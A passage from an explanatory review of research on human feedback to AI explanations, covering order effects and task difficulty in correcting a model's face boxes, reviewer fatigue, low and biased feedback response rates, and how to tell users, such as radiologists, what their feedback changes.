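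The order in which people saw the model's mistakes had its clearest effect on difficult pictures where the model's box was wrong. On these pictures, the boxes left by people who had seen more mistakes early overlapped the model's by 19% on average, compared with 24% in the other two groups. They were slightly less inclined to follow the model's mistakes. Their answers about accuracy and trust were no different from the other groups'.

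The second experiment had 354 participants and two sessions. In the first session, the model was right 40%, 60% or 80% of the time, depending on the group. Pesenti and colleagues then told everyone that the model had been updated, and gave all the groups the same second session. In that session, feedback quality averaged 0.78 in every group, and the groups did not differ significantly in how much they agreed with the model. The researchers suggest that people may reset their expectations when they hear about an update.

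| | Cooking videos | Face boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the task | Answer questions with the model's help | Check and correct the model |
| Who chose what to examine | The participant | The software |
| Could people correct the model? | No | Yes |
| How people could check an answer | Watch the videos | Look at the picture |
| Effect of order | More errors after seeing strengths first | Very small |

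The effort of checking probably explains some of the difference. Students could save time by trusting the search tool, so their first impression could determine whether they opened a video. In the face task, people had to look at every picture. A busy radiologist who can accept a heatmap without studying the film may behave more like the students.

The instructions also limit what the face experiments show about explanations. Pesenti and colleagues describe the box as the model's explanation for detecting a face, but they told participants that the model's job was to locate the face. As far as the participants knew, they were correcting an answer. Judging a reason separately from an answer may be harder and may leave more room for first impressions.

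The difficulty of the picture mattered far more than the order. In the first experiment, when the box was already exactly right, people's final box overlapped it by 92% on easy pictures but only 67% on difficult ones, so people had made many correct boxes worse. Developers can easily deal with order effects by shuffling the cases, but shuffling won't help if reviewers can't see the right answer. For those cases, developers need second opinions or an "unsure" button.

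### Fatigue

Judging many items can also tire people. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled the sentiment of texts in several batches. On average, they gave the same label about 1.4 to 1.5 times in a row at the start, and 1.7 to 1.9 times in a row by the sixth and seventh batches. Runs of five or more identical labels also became more common, mainly for two of the three people. Agreement between the labellers fell most steeply in the sixth and seventh batches.

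This fits the idea that tired people stop thinking about each case, but three people are too few to show how common the problem is. They were also labelling texts rather than judging explanations. Developers could look for the same pattern in their own data, such as a reviewer accepting 30 heatmaps in a row at three seconds each. They could also occasionally include an explanation they know is wrong to see whether the reviewer still notices.

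### Who responds?

Experiments usually require all participants to give feedback, but most products make it optional, and few people give it. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), 372 users of a chat tool for software developers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to about 0.6% of the tool's responses. In *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025), more than 95% of users reported at most one in 100 of the recommended videos they saw. The feedback buttons took several clicks to reach, so many people may have skipped the videos they disliked instead of reporting them.

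Response rates can be much higher when people have agreed to give feedback. In a trial described in *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026), participants sent 96 pieces of feedback for 111 conversations with an AI assistant for genetic analysis. None of these figures covers feedback on explanations, but there is little reason to think users would be more willing to rate an explanation than an answer.

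A low response rate would matter less if the people who responded were typical. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyses ratings of the chatbot Claude, warns that they may not be, because people may be more likely to rate conversations that went very well or very badly. If p is the share of users who are satisfied, then

share of positive ratings = (p × response rate of satisfied users) ÷ (p × response rate of satisfied users + (1 − p) × response rate of dissatisfied users)

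Suppose 80% of users are satisfied with an explanation, but 1% of satisfied users rate it, compared with 10% of dissatisfied users. The share of positive ratings would then be 0.008 ÷ (0.008 + 0.020), or 29%. Collecting more ratings in the same way would make this figure more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 80%. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) uses ratios of up to ten to one between the two groups' response rates in its simulations.

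Developers might still be able to compare two explanations. If 90% of users were satisfied with the other one and the response rates were the same, 47% of its ratings would be positive, so the better explanation would still score higher. But the comparison fails if one version annoys people more intensely or has a more prominent button. It is safer to ask a random sample of users directly and keep their answers separate from the voluntary ratings.

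### What to tell users about their feedback

Users can't easily tell what happens to their feedback. In the first 2026 experiment, people who were told that the system was updating gave an average rating of 4.71 out of 7 when asked whether it used their feedback correctly, although it had used none. A short wait and a notice convinced many of them, so a developer could easily mislead users without intending to.

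Smith-Renner and colleagues recommend telling people how the system treats their feedback and how accurate it could become. If the system doesn't learn from feedback, developers should make sure users don't think it does.

| What the verdict does | What a radiologist could read beside the button |
|---|---|
| Goes into a log for developers | "Our team reads a sample of these responses. The software does not learn from them." |
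| Changes which explanations appear | "This will change the explanations you see. It will not change any diagnosis." |
| May be used to retrain the model | "A specialist will check your correction before we use it. It may affect future diagnoses for all patients." |

A radiologist who rejects the heatmap explaining a model's diagnosis needs to know whether this also counts as rejecting the diagnosis. Otherwise, a radiologist who agrees that the patient has pneumonia may accept a bad explanation so as not to change the diagnosis.

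These messages might not increase trust. In the same experiment, people who thought the system was learning trusted it no more than those who didn't, though they never saw it improve. Honeycutt and colleagues cite earlier work in which people became frustrated when they couldn't see what their feedback had changed. Developers should therefore tell people when they have acted on a correction and when they have decided not to. For example, they could tell the radiologist how much swapping the marker changed the X-ray classifier's predictions before and after retraining.

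If people do remember the mistakes they fix better than the cases they accept, it could help to show the radiologist a tally after a session, such as six heatmaps corrected and 34 confirmed. None of these experiments tested this. The films would need to be chosen at random, because unusually difficult ones would make the classifier look worse than it is.
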